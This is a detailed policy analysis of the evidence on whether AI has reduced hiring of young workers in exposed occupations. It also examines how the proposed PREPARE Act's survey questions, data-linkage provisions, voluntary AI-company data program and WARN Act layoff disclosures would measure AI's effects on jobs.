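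Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026) used the linked employer and worker records behind the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. These records do not include occupations, so the paper compared industries within each state. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. The main cause was a drop in hiring that began immediately after the release.

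An immediate drop fits a little poorly with the theory that AI caused it, because few firms can have replaced junior staff with ChatGPT in early 2023. Even in mid-2025, only about 9 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Some managers may have held off hiring because of what they expected AI to do, but that would be hard to establish now without records of their thinking at the time.

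The CPS offers weaker evidence in the same direction. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in the most exposed occupations averaged 14 percent lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Older workers showed no such decrease. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, economists at the Dallas Fed also used the CPS and found that young employment fell in exposed occupations, mostly because fewer people moved straight into work from outside the labor force. People who might have made that move, such as new graduates, do not count as unemployed if they stay in school or stop looking for work, which helps explain why the unemployment rate has moved so little.

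### Does the gap extend beyond ADP's customers?

The firms in the ADP sample are larger than average, and more of their workers are in exposed occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey (ACS), a large annual household survey by the Census Bureau. The table shows employment growth from 2022 to 2024 among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus growth in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points.

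| Industries | ADP | ACS | 95 percent range for the ACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 | −2.2 | −5.5 to +1.1 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 | −35.3 to −7.2 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 | +10.4 to +38.6 |

The ACS and ADP data almost agree in white-collar industries, where one would expect AI to matter most, but they point in opposite directions in education, health and public administration. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the ACS after improving its estimates of migration, which may explain part of the disagreement. Without the weights, the overall ACS gap grows from 2.2 to 4.7 points, still only about a third of the ADP gap. Young people may also have found AI-exposed jobs at firms outside the ADP sample, such as startups.

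There is good reason to think the gap exists in office industries, but much less reason to apply the 19 percent figure to the whole country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that the ideal data would cover every job, be collected frequently, and include each worker's age and occupation. State wage records would come fairly close if all employers had to report their workers' occupations.

### What else could explain weak hiring?

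Palagashvili showed the senators a chart in which job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in spring 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. The chart came from *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) by Iscenko and Curto Millet, who both work for Google and doubt that AI explains the weakness in entry-level jobs. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive for firms to expand. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* also notes that the timing fits the rise in interest rates better than the release of ChatGPT.

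Interest rates look like a less convincing explanation for the gap now than they did in 2023, because it kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall. AI exposure also tends to be lower in the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction jobs. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths stayed at about 18 percentage points. They concede that their measure of sensitivity relies on rate changes before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. Tucker estimated that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment through mid-2025, but not for the sudden drop in hiring.

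Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely. Relative to the least exposed occupations, employment of young workers in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 percentage points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. Reversing the boom accounts for only the first 13 points of that fall, so the other 17 need a different explanation. To separate the effects of interest rates from those of AI, researchers would need monthly data on firms' hiring by occupation, along with each firm's borrowing and AI use. The rise in rates would have little effect on a firm with plenty of cash and no debt, but AI would still affect it.

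The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment has risen over the last three years among young workers both with and without college degrees, although those without degrees are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. The institute takes this as a sign that AI is probably not behind the weak labor market. When firms do little hiring or firing, people looking for a first job suffer most, whatever the reason.

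But a general slowdown and an AI effect could both be happening. Among occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers grew in those least exposed to AI and shrank in those most exposed. A general slowdown does not obviously explain that difference. School and college records linked to later pay and occupation would help by showing where graduates in each class found their first jobs and how many found none.

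Remote work is another possible explanation for weaker junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argued in *The Broken Ladder* that it has damaged early careers. Beginners are harder to train when they work from home, so firms may prefer people who already know the job. Using online career profiles and job postings, they found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakened a lot once they accounted for remote work.

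Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not get that result with payroll data. When they accounted for remote work, the gap shrank only from about 18 to 15 points. The gap also appeared in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler identified junior workers by the seniority of their roles, while Brynjolfsson's team used age. Firms that took up remote work early also tended to adopt AI early, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Separating them would require data from the same firms on remote work, AI adoption and whether new hires sat near the people training them.

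Education is the hardest explanation to dismiss. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap fell from about 18 points to 9 and was only marginally significant. With a slightly different set of firms, it fell from 19 to 6 and was no longer significant. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared, or demand for them may have fallen for other reasons. Or AI may be good at what colleges teach, in which case accounting for education removes part of AI's own effect.

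Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities with the payroll data, because exposed occupations and occupations full of graduates are largely the same ones. The most useful comparison would be between firms that use AI heavily and firms that don't but recruit from the same graduating classes. The ADP records can't be used for this because the firms in them are anonymous. Even if the firms were named, researchers would have to account for the fact that firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may already have been growing or shrinking.

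The exposure ratings are also somewhat uncertain. The ones behind the 19 percent figure are estimates of what a 2023 model could do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results with five other measures, so the choice of rating probably doesn't drive the finding. Still, it would be better to measure what workers actually do with AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) have begun to do this in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, using a nationally representative survey of AI use by detailed task. The share of workers using AI for their jobs rose from 33 percent in August 2024 to 45 percent in May 2026, according to a summary by Equitable Growth, a research organization that helped fund the work.

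AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs. The continued widening of the gap and the link with automation are hard to explain otherwise. AI's share of the 19 percent is unknown and could be half or less.

### Pay and job advertisements

Rogers compared job postings in Indiana for the subcommittee. Since 2022, they had fallen by 41 percent in occupations with high AI exposure and by 35 percent in those with less. Most of the decline was therefore common to both groups. Postings in the high-exposure occupations were about 9 percent lower than if they had fallen at the same rate as the rest.

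Advertised wages rose by 16 percent in the exposed occupations and by 11 percent in the others. The unemployment rate among exposed workers was one percentage point lower than among other workers in 2022, but the two rates were nearly the same by the autumn of 2025. Rogers thought this looked more like "market-based repricing", with some occupations losing ground and others gaining pay, than like mass job elimination.

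She may be right, but average advertised wages can rise even if no job pays more. Suppose a firm advertises a junior job at $50,000 and a senior one at $100,000. If it stops hiring juniors, its average advertised wage rises from $75,000 to $100,000. Postings are also an imperfect guide to hiring, because firms can advertise jobs they are in no hurry to fill.

National figures on pay are mixed. Rogers cited the Dallas Fed's finding that wages had risen since late 2022 by 7.5 percent across all industries, 8.5 percent in the most exposed ones, and nearly 17 percent in computer systems design. These averages could also have risen because firms hired fewer low-paid beginners. Tucker found that earnings of early-career workers grew slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay by exposure at any age. Base pay excludes bonuses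 and stock, which matter most in highly paid exposed occupations such as software development.

To find out whether AI is raising or lowering pay for particular skills, researchers would need several years of data on total pay and hours for the same job at the same level of seniority. Job advertisements and quarterly wage records each provide only part of this data.

### People who leave payroll work

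Payroll data exclude people who work for themselves, so some of the young people absent from ADP's records may be freelancing. Palagashvili studied this possibility using the Census Bureau's data on business applications. The Bureau flags applications from businesses likely to hire employees soon. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026, applications without this flag rose by 26.8 percent in four exposed sectors: professional services, information, education, and finance and insurance. They fell by 0.4 percent in construction and wholesale trade, her comparison group. Flagged applications fell by 6.4 percent in the exposed sectors.

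Many of these applications may never lead to a business with customers. But the CPS shows a similar pattern among people already working for themselves. Solo self-employment rose by 20 percent in the ten most exposed occupations between 2022–23 and 2025, and hardly changed in the ten least exposed. Among management analysts, an occupation that includes many consultants, the solo self-employed share rose from 5.6 to 7.0 percent while total employment grew.

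Palagashvili's explanation is that AI can now do some of the research, drafting and design that consultants used to need colleagues for. She calls her results descriptive, not causal. They show that two groups of sectors diverged, but not that the people filing applications used AI or would have stayed employees without it. The two groups had moved together until the end of 2023, which makes the comparison more credible, but anything else that affected them differently from 2024 onward could have produced the same numbers. Construction, for example, depends heavily on interest rates, and wholesale trade on tariffs. Her data also can't distinguish a wave of professionals who lost their jobs and were trying to make a living as consultants from a wave of people who quit to do something they preferred.

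Her testimony gives no breakdown by age, so it does not show whether the missing young employees are among the new freelancers. Probably few are, since clients usually pay consultants for experience. Palagashvili has proposed linking the applications to Census records of businesses without employees, which would show how many applications led to businesses that earned anything. If the Bureau also linked them to the founders' earlier wage records, researchers could see who had lost a job shortly before filing and whether they earned more or less afterward. Researchers would still have to ask the founders whether AI was the cause.

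## What new data would the bill collect on AI use and job changes?

As introduced, the PREPARE Act would give federal agencies a lot of new data on how people use AI at work, but much less on what happens to their jobs. Section 203 would add questions about AI to five existing surveys. Section 104 would have the Census Bureau try to publish figures on moves between occupations, and section 202 would encourage companies to share their records of AI use. None of these sections requires the Census Bureau to link firms' answers about AI to their hiring records. Linking them would probably do more than any new survey question to settle the dispute over young workers.

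### Questions in five surveys

Within a year of enactment, the Census Bureau would have to add or improve AI questions in the Annual Business Survey, the CPS and the BTOS, according to AGORA's *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025* (2025), an online copy of the bill's text. BLS would have to do the same in the Occupational Requirements Survey, which asks employers what their jobs demand, including education, training and physical effort, and in the American Time Use Survey, which asks people to recount everything they did the previous day.

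The questions would have to seek five kinds of information:

- which types of AI people and firms use, so that analysts can separate language models from simple predictive models
- which occupations or tasks AI affects most
- how AI changes skill requirements and spending on training, including any shortage of people who can develop or run it
- how intensively and how often people use AI
- how AI changes the results of work, such as the time it takes or the quantity and quality of output

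Section 203 does not list hiring, layoffs or pay, so the agencies could ask about them but would not have to. The BTOS supplement already has a question about total employment.

Section 203 also doesn't set a schedule. The Census Bureau has included AI questions in the Annual Business Survey only in some years, and it could comply by writing better questions and asking them once. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag 2026) recommends asking a fixed core of AI questions in that survey every year and adding a yearly AI supplement to the BTOS. Results from the Annual Business Survey would still be slow to appear. The Bureau published the AI results of the 2023 survey, which covered 2020 to 2022, in the fall of 2024. On the same timetable, questions added to the 2028 survey would produce results in late 2029.

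The agencies would also have some freedom to decide what counts as AI. The bill's general definition, taken from a 2020 law, is broad enough to include a spam filter. For the survey questions, the Commerce Secretary or the Labor Secretary could narrow it, for example to language models, or exclude kinds of AI that are no longer at the frontier.

A narrower question is easier to answer, since managers don't always know which of their software contains AI. But a question about language models would miss an insurer that settles claims with an older predictive model and employs fewer adjusters as a result. If the agencies kept updating the question to cover the newest AI, they would have trouble comparing one year with the next, as happened when the Census Bureau broadened the BTOS question in November 2025. They could reduce this problem by asking half the sample the old question and half the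 new one for a few months. The bill neither requires nor prevents this.

The two secretaries would have to consult each other about the definition, but they would have to promote consistency only "as appropriate and feasible". The same worker could therefore count as an AI user in one survey but not in another.

The CPS questions would probably be the most valuable of the five sets, because the same interviews already cover people's jobs and hours. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) includes three draft monthly questions asking whether people used generative AI for work in the past month, how often, and whether their employer provided it. A longer annual supplement would ask how many extra hours people would need without AI, whether their immediate team had grown or shrunk because of it, and why non-users don't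 use it. Palagashvili wants the CPS to collect data on which tasks AI affects and whether it has changed people's duties, hours, training needs or work arrangements.

CPS interviewers return to the same addresses a year later, so researchers could check whether people who used AI every day one spring still had jobs the next. They would lose anyone who had moved, including people who moved for a new job. The sample would also remain too small to study young workers in particular occupations. Goldschlag also points out that workers are poorly placed to explain why their employer hired or laid off staff.

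BLS has started on the time use survey without waiting for the bill. On 10 July 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) asked for public comments by 8 September on a set of AI questions. It planned to use the questions for two years from January 2027 if the White House's Office of Management and Budget approved them, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026). The survey would be the first federal one to connect people's AI use with a detailed record of their day.

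Such a record could show whether accountants who use AI spend less time at work than accountants who don't. It would be weaker evidence that AI caused the difference. Each person describes only one day, so BLS can't compare the same accountant before and after adopting AI.

### What the March letter wanted

In a March 2026 letter, nine senators asked for two large additions that the PREPARE Act leaves out. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the group, and Senator Warner's office (2026) released the letter on 6 March.

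According to the text from the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, one of the senators' requests was for employers to report in JOLTS the occupations and wages of the people they hired and of those who left, and how many hires, job postings and layoffs were directly related to AI. Occupation data from JOLTS would help fill a gap. BLS has a separate employer survey that covers occupations in detail, but each estimate pools three years of responses, so it can show changes only over three-year periods, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets*.

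The Foundation for American Innovation thinks JOLTS is the wrong place for this information. Only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete the survey each month, and they mostly report totals. If they had to look up the occupation and pay of everyone who joined or left, more of them might stop answering. The foundation would rather have states add occupations to the wage records that almost every employer already files.

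Goldschlag also opposes adding occupations to JOLTS but would add questions about AI. BLS could ask businesses whether they use AI and, at least for a few years, how many hires and departures resulted from it. He expects the answers about hires and departures to become less reliable as firms forget how they worked before AI or change other things at the same time.

The yes-or-no question seems well worth adding. The hypothetical call center that let 15 agents leave without replacing them would then appear in JOLTS as an AI user with 15 quits and no hires. If a quarter of 7,500 responding businesses used AI, BLS could compare almost 1,900 AI users with the rest every month. That sample would be too small to study individual occupations but perhaps large enough to show whether AI users as a group were hiring less.

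The other large request was to add a new cohort, with questions about AI, to the National Longitudinal Surveys, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) follows the same people for decades. BLS was already preparing a new cohort, which Congress had told it to begin planning in fiscal year 2021, according to a BLS timeline. In a privacy document for the new survey, BLS describes plans to interview about 17,000 young people and their parents or caregivers starting in the fall of 2027.

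It was still undecided whether the questionnaire would cover AI. BLS had scheduled a trial with about 800 young people for early 2026, so there was little time to add questions. The Foundation for American Innovation drafted questions on how often respondents use AI, whether it has changed their tasks at work, and what their schools allow. The answers could eventually show whether teenagers who relied on AI for schoolwork earned more or less as adults. Most of that evidence would arrive in the 2030s, too late to help this year's graduates, but the long wait is a good reason to include AI questions in the first round.

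The letter's third request, for AI and task questions in the CPS, largely matches section 203, although the senators wanted a supplement and the bill leaves the format to the agencies. The senators also asked for more data linkage, partnerships with organizations outside government and more frequent reports. A separate bill, summarized by Senator Kelly's office (2026), includes the longitudinal surveys and would require AI questions in the BTOS every quarter for ten years.

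In March the Labor Department told FedScoop that it was reviewing the letter. BLS announced its time use questions four months later. The questions may have been a response to pressure from Congress, but the letter did not mention the time use survey.

### Linking AI use to hiring and pay

Palagashvili's first objection is that the bill would collect more answers about AI from businesses without linking those answers to what happens to the businesses' workers. She suggested that Congress direct the Census Bureau to link the answers securely to the LEHD records of jobs and pay. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, found the same gap.

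The Bureau already holds both sets of data, so businesses would not have to answer any more questions. If firms that use AI hired fewer people aged 22 to 24 over the next few quarters than firms that don't, with similar size, industry and past growth, that would be better evidence than a manager's opinion about why employment changed.

The survey reaches enough businesses to make this worthwhile. Goldschlag puts the BTOS response rate at about 10 to 15 percent, so a full cycle yields responses from 120,000 to 180,000 businesses, of which 30,000 to 45,000 would be AI users at the current rate of AI use. The main drawback is the delay, which Beech puts at four to six months for the LEHD data and Goldschlag puts at about nine months for the published indicators. A question in JOLTS would produce results faster but from far fewer firms, so there is a case for doing both.

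Linkage would be more informative if the payroll records included occupations, which was Palagashvili's second priority. In one of the two methods Goldschlag describes, the Census Bureau could get them from federal income tax returns, where people write their occupation. Researchers have made progress in turning those entries into standard codes. But people file once a year, so the returns would not show when during the year someone changed occupation.

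Alternatively, states could require employers to include occupations in their wage records, as Washington State already does. Rogers wanted the bill to direct the Research Hub and the data programs to use the states' records instead of building a parallel system, and to pay states to modernize and link those records. Section 104 would do part of this by letting the Census Bureau run small pilot projects with states that collect job titles or occupation codes, but it authorizes no new money.

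The federal government has limited power over what data states collect. The Foundation for American Innovation says Congress could require states to collect data on workers' occupations, fund the work, or have the Labor Department write standards for states to adopt voluntarily. A House Appropriations Committee draft for fiscal year 2027 recommended common standards, and the RESULTS Act, a separate bill, also deals with wage records. Employers would have some extra work in any case, because payroll titles don't always match official occupations. An employee listed as an "associate", for example, may be a lawyer or a shop assistant.

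Neither wage records nor the bill's business surveys would cover self-employed people without employees. The CPS and the time use survey would include some of them, but Palagashvili also wants a regular series on new solo businesses. Linking business applications to records of businesses without employees, as she proposes, would make this possible. The Census Bureau could identify what distinguished the applications that became working solo businesses and flag similar new ones, as it already does for applications likely to lead to businesses with employees.

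She would add a second flag for businesses whose names or descriptions suggest that they work with AI. This would identify some startups that sell AI, but probably not a bookkeeper who can now work alone because software does an assistant's work. The PREPARE Act includes neither series.

### Moves between occupations

Section 104 comes closer to measuring what happens to workers. The Census Bureau's online tool, the J2J Explorer, shows how people move between jobs in different industries and places. Because the underlying records lack occupations, the tool can't show how many receptionists become customer service representatives.

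Under the bill's pilot project, the Bureau would produce similar figures for at least 15 occupations. The Labor Secretary would choose them within 240 days of enactment and update the list at least every two years. The Bureau would have to publish figures for one quarter within 18 months of enactment, and then for at least one quarter in each fiscal year. The requirement would end four years after enactment, so the pilot might produce only three or four quarters of data, on 15 of the 867 detailed occupations. Those figures would be hard to compare unless the Bureau chose the same quarter each year, because people change jobs more in some seasons than in others.

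Heck's testimony shows why such data would be useful. His team analyzed 130 million job transitions over ten years and identified what it calls gateway jobs, such as customer service, which people can enter from low-paid work and which give them the skills for better jobs. About 60 million people have gateway jobs, and 62 percent of them have no four-year degree.

The figure of 130 million workers is a national estimate, not the number of people Heck's team followed. It comes from an annual supplement to the CPS, which asks people about their current job and their main job in the previous year. Each person therefore reports at most one job change. One worker might go from cashier to customer service, and a different worker from customer service to human resources. The supplement is reasonable for finding common routes, but it can't show how many cashiers ever reach human resources.

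Many of these routes pass through occupations that AI could change. Heck, Muro and colleagues (2026), in *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs*, combined data on the routes with Anthropic's measure of AI exposure. They found that nearly 11 million workers without four-year degrees had gateway jobs in highly exposed occupations, almost 8 million of them in six occupations. About half the routes from gateway jobs to better-paid ones were also highly exposed.

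These figures don't predict how many routes will close. Heck and colleagues counted the top quarter of occupations as highly exposed, so a quarter would qualify even if AI had barely changed any of them. Exposure also differs by place. About 24 percent of workers without degrees in Milwaukee had highly exposed gateway jobs, compared with 35.5 percent in Palm Bay, Florida. If the pilot produced only national figures, local workforce boards would not see this difference.

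Data on moves between occupations could show some changes that job counts miss. Suppose 1,000 customer service representatives used to move into human resources each quarter, and now only 500 do. If moves from other occupations into human resources also halved, human resources departments were probably hiring less. If only moves from customer service fell, that job might have stopped teaching the skills those departments want, as Heck fears. But employers might instead have changed how they screen applicants, and someone would have to interview them to find out.

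However, the Census Bureau might never publish the series. It could issue a public report instead if its director decided that the work was not feasible or would cost much more than it was worth. The director would first have to consult the Labor Secretary and the government's chief statistician and review the expert comments that the bill requires the Labor Department to gather. The report would have to identify the obstacles, describe the laws, money or standards needed to overcome them, and compare the costs with the expected benefits.

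The Bureau seems fairly likely to use this exception, because most states don't collect data on occupations and the bill provides no extra money for the project. But the Bureau needs to cover only 15 occupations, and it could combine surveys, administrative records and payroll data from private companies. A good report on the obstacles would help Congress write a better law, but it wouldn't help people decide this year whether to train for jobs such as customer service representative.

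### Access for researchers

Outside researchers could do some of this work if they had access to the individual records. About 28 percent of the state-level BTOS figures are missing from the published data because the Census Bureau withholds numbers that might reveal confidential information, according to Goldschlag. A researcher with approved access could use the survey answers behind many of the missing figures.

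BLS would have a year to collect proposals for giving researchers access to individual records and report on the proposals' value, risks and costs. The bill would not itself grant access, though Rogers called researcher access one of its most consequential elements. BLS could suggest using a secure remote platform or the National Secure Data Service, a demonstration project of the National Science Foundation.

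Rogers, who has dealt with the present system, described slow approvals, agencies' differing rules for checking results before release, and limited capacity to link federal and state data. She wanted Congress to specify what better access would mean. Congress could speed up data agreements, pay for linkage, or expand the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, through which approved researchers use confidential records. These options would help different people. For example, a new data center would do little for a researcher who has waited a year for approval if the approval process stayed the same.

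### Data from AI companies

Section 202 would set up a voluntary program for AI developers, companies that use AI, and other private organizations to share anonymized data on AI use at work. BLS would run the program with the Commerce Department and the White House science office. The definitions are broad enough to include a chatbot maker, a cloud provider, and a bank that runs AI for its own staff. A payroll company could join as one of the other organizations.

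Under the bill, the government could use these companies' data only for statistical purposes, not for regulatory enforcement or antitrust cases. It would have to keep the data confidential, and the data would be exempt from public records requests. Companies would have good reason to want these protections before sharing commercially sensitive information. But the protections also mean that section 202 would do little to help Hassan hold individual corporations accountable when they replace workers. Among the bill's data provisions, only the separate layoff disclosure could do much to serve that aim.

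Some AI companies already publish data on how people use their products, and Goldschlag describes three such studies from 2025. In Anthropic's first Economic Index, software development and writing made up about half of Claude use, and in 36 percent of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the occupation's tasks. OpenAI found that writing was the most common task on ChatGPT. Microsoft researchers used Copilot conversations to score how applicable AI was to each occupation.

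These records have an advantage over surveys because nobody has to remember or estimate what they used AI for. They are also large enough to show uses that a survey of a few thousand people would miss. But a conversation usually shows the task more clearly than the user's occupation. A shop owner who asks for help with a lease may look like a lawyer, and a student doing programming homework may look like a programmer. The 36 percent figure does not mean that people in those occupations use AI for a quarter of their working hours, or even that most of them use it at all.

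One company's customers are also not a representative sample of the workforce. If programmers switched from a company that shared its data to one that didn't, AI use in programming would appear to fall even if their use hadn't changed. An insurer that builds a model into its claims system might replace more work than thousands of people chatting with an assistant, but leave fewer conversations to study. Usage records also don't show whom the insurer hired or laid off. And companies can stop publishing whenever they no longer see a benefit, as Goldschlag warns.

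A federal program could fix some of these problems. The Labor Secretary would have to set common definitions, formats and quality standards so that companies' figures could be compared. The department would also have to develop methods to make the data as representative as feasible and to detect and reduce selection bias, which arises when the companies that take part differ from those that don't. Each dataset would come with a description of its sources, methods and known gaps.

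Rogers doubted that this would be enough. She expected bias both in which firms volunteered and in how they described their use of AI. Suppose 1,000 firms use AI and 200 of them have used it to cut staff. If 20 of those 200 volunteer, along with 400 of the other 800, about 5 percent of the firms in the data would have cut staff, compared with 20 percent of all 1,000. Adjusting for size and industry would not correct this if the firms that stayed out were otherwise like those that volunteered.

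She therefore wanted Congress to require a check of the volunteered data against independent records, such as wage records, before anyone used it to make decisions about training money. Statistical agencies could see, for instance, whether the volunteers' payrolls had grown faster than those of similar firms that had not joined. The bill requires methods for dealing with selection bias but not this check.

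The bill does not define "anonymized," and the definition would affect whether agencies could make such a check firm by firm. If companies removed only the names of individual users, agencies could still match business customers to payroll records. Goldschlag recommends doing this under strict privacy rules, much as researchers already match the businesses named on patents. If companies also removed business names, agencies could compare only totals for industries or occupations.

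The Labor Secretary would have to publish statistics from the program at least every six months, unless publishing them would do more harm than good to the effort to collect and share data. Companies that agreed would appear on a public list of participants. Within two years of enactment, the secretary would have to tell Congress how many companies had joined, how good and useful their data were, and what had kept others from joining.

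## Would layoff notices reveal jobs lost to AI?

Layoff notices would reveal some jobs lost to AI, mainly at large workplaces that cut many jobs at once and whose managers say AI was a reason. Section 204 of the PREPARE Act would add a statement about AI to the notices that employers must already send before a mass layoff. It would not require notices from any other employers, so the data would still miss layoffs that the existing law doesn't cover.

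### Who must give notice now

In 1973, members of Congress first proposed requiring employers to warn workers of mass layoffs. Congress passed the *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (WARN Act) in 1988, and the law has hardly changed since, according to a 2013 primer by the Congressional Research Service, *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*. It applies to businesses that have at least 100 employees, not counting part-timers, or 100 employees of any kind who together work at least 4,000 hours a week. Federal, state and local governments are exempt.

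A covered employer must give 60 days' written notice before either of two events at a single site:

- a plant closing, which means shutting down the site, or a facility or "operating unit" within it, at the cost of at least 50 jobs within 30 days
- a mass layoff, which means cutting at least 500 jobs within 30 days without a plant closing, or at least 50 jobs if they make up 33 percent or more of the workforce at the site

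A "plant closing" can include shutting a single operating unit within an office. An insurer that closes its claims department would probably qualify, even if everyone else in the building kept working.

Employers send the notice to the affected workers or their union, to the state agency that helps laid-off workers, and to the head of the local government, often a mayor. An employer can give less notice if it could not have foreseen the circumstances, such as the sudden loss of a major client. This exception would rarely apply to layoffs due to AI, since companies usually plan AI systems months ahead.

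The Labor Department writes the regulations but cannot investigate or punish violations, so workers, unions or local governments have to sue in federal court. An employer that gave no notice can owe each worker up to 60 days of back pay and benefits. It can also face a penalty of up to $500 a day for failing to notify the local government, but avoids this penalty if it pays the workers in full within three weeks. Federal courts cannot use the WARN Act to stop a layoff.

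Many employers seem not to comply. In a 2003 study described by the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, compared notices filed with the states against BLS records of layoffs and closings. It could match only 717 of 5,349 notices to a recorded event. It also found 1,257 events that appeared to need a notice but had none. If each matched notice covers one event, employers gave notice of only about 36 percent of the events that required it. These figures are old, but Congress has not strengthened enforcement since.

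### One site, several ways to cut jobs

An employer with 400 full-time workers at one site normally has to give notice of a layoff only if it affects at least 33 percent of them, or 132 people. A layoff of 120 could therefore be missing from the notices even if AI had replaced all 120 workers, while a layoff of 140 would appear even if AI accounted for only a few of the lost jobs.

Larger employers can lay off even more people without notice, such as 499 at a headquarters with 5,000 workers. They also don't have to add up layoffs at different sites, so a bank could cut 40 jobs at each of 50 offices, 2,000 in all, without giving notice.

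The law makes it somewhat harder to avoid notice by splitting up a layoff. If the employer with 400 workers laid off 120 and then another 20 within 90 days, it would have to count them together unless it could show that the causes were separate. If the 120 made up an entire operating unit, the layoff would count as a plant closing and require notice.

The WARN Act does not require notice of jobs lost through attrition, because its definition of an employment loss excludes voluntary departures and retirements. If 35 people quit or retire every quarter and the employer replaces none of them, it sheds 140 jobs in a year without a notice. Notices also do not count the people the employer would otherwise have hired. The payroll studies found that slower hiring was the main reason for the decline in young workers' employment, so notices would miss most of that decline even if employers filled them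 in honestly.

The WARN Act also treats anyone who has worked for the employer for fewer than six of the past 12 months as part-time. A firm that hired 60 graduates in July and laid them off in December would not have to count them toward the thresholds. They would be due a notice only if enough longer-serving colleagues also lost their jobs.

### What section 204 would add

Under the U.S. Senate bill, if AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff that already requires notice, the employer would have to include a statement in the notice giving:

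- the fact that AI was a substantial factor
- the type of AI and how the employer uses it
- an estimate of the percentage of the job losses attributable to AI
- any steps the employer took beforehand to retrain workers for its own needs

The Labor Secretary would have 300 days after enactment to issue guidance on how to decide whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate the percentage. The requirement would apply to notices issued a year or more after enactment, so employers would have about two months to study the guidance. If the bill became law at the start of January 2027, the first statements would come in January 2028 and cover layoffs planned for March or later.

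An employer would comply by making a "good-faith statement" that includes a good-faith estimate of the percentage. The employer could therefore be wrong without breaking the law, which is reasonable, since nobody can calculate the percentage exactly. The bill's broad definition of AI would apply, and officials could not narrow it as they could for survey questions. In principle, an employer would have to consider a 15-year-old scheduling program as well as a new language model.

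Section 204 covers only mass layoffs, and the WARN Act's definition of a mass layoff excludes those that result from a plant closing. So an employer that shut down an entire site or operating unit because of AI would have to give notice but would not have to mention AI. Suppose two insurers each employ 300 people at one site, 120 of them in claims. One lays off 100 claims workers and keeps 20 to check the AI's decisions, so it would have to disclose its use of AI. The other lays off all 120 and closes the department, so it probably would not have to. The sponsors could fix this by adding "plant closing or" before "mass layoff".

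The bill also wouldn't require employers to send the statements to any federal agency. One of its stated purposes is to collect information on AI-related layoffs through better WARN disclosures, but section 204 leaves the list of recipients unchanged. Under section 302, the National Science Foundation could hold a forecasting contest on "AI-related mass-layoff reports", but no section requires anyone to compile those reports. BLS or a researcher would have to gather the statements from the states, as the auditors did for their 2003 study. In 2007 the House passed a bill that would have required employers to notify the Labor Secretary as well, but the Senate never acted on it.

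It is also unclear what would happen to an employer that left out the statement. The WARN Act provides back pay to workers who did not receive timely notice. A worker whose notice arrived on time but omitted AI could argue that the notice was not proper. The employer could reply that the worker had all the warning the law requires. Even if the courts agreed with the worker, the worker would have to show that AI was a substantial factor, and the employer would have most of the evidence.

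### The case for disclosure

At the July hearing, Hassan said that companies would have to "publicly disclose" mass layoffs in which they replaced workers with AI, according to Rev's transcript. But the bill would not require publication. Many states post the notices they receive, or at least a list of them, but section 204 would not require a state to post the part about AI.

Liebert replied that headlines about AI layoffs come mainly from a few companies, and that knowing which jobs are disappearing would help schools and employers decide what to teach. This seems the best argument for section 204, because it doesn't depend on an accurate percentage. A claims clerk who learns that software has taken over the work has a reason to reconsider applying for the same job at another insurer, and a state agency could offer the clerk a different course. The statement would reach both of them about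 60 days before the layoff, much sooner than any survey would.

The fourth item might also encourage employers to retrain workers a little more. A company that has to report its efforts may prefer to have something to report, though it could write "none" and still comply.

### How much of a layoff is due to AI?

Even an employer trying to be accurate would struggle with the percentage. Suppose the employer with 400 workers loses a fifth of its customers in the same year it installs an AI system that cuts the labor needed per customer by a fifth. It now needs 256 workers (400 × 0.8 × 0.8), so it lays off 144.

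Without AI, the employer would have laid off 80 people because of the lost customers. By that reasoning, AI accounts for the other 64 layoffs, or 44 percent of the total. But if the employer had kept its customers, AI alone would have led it to lay off 80 people, or 56 percent of the total. Both estimates are honest, and the employer could also defend any figure in between. It could even attribute the whole mass layoff to AI, because the 80 layoffs from lost customers alone would have been only 20 percent of the workforce, too few to require a notice.

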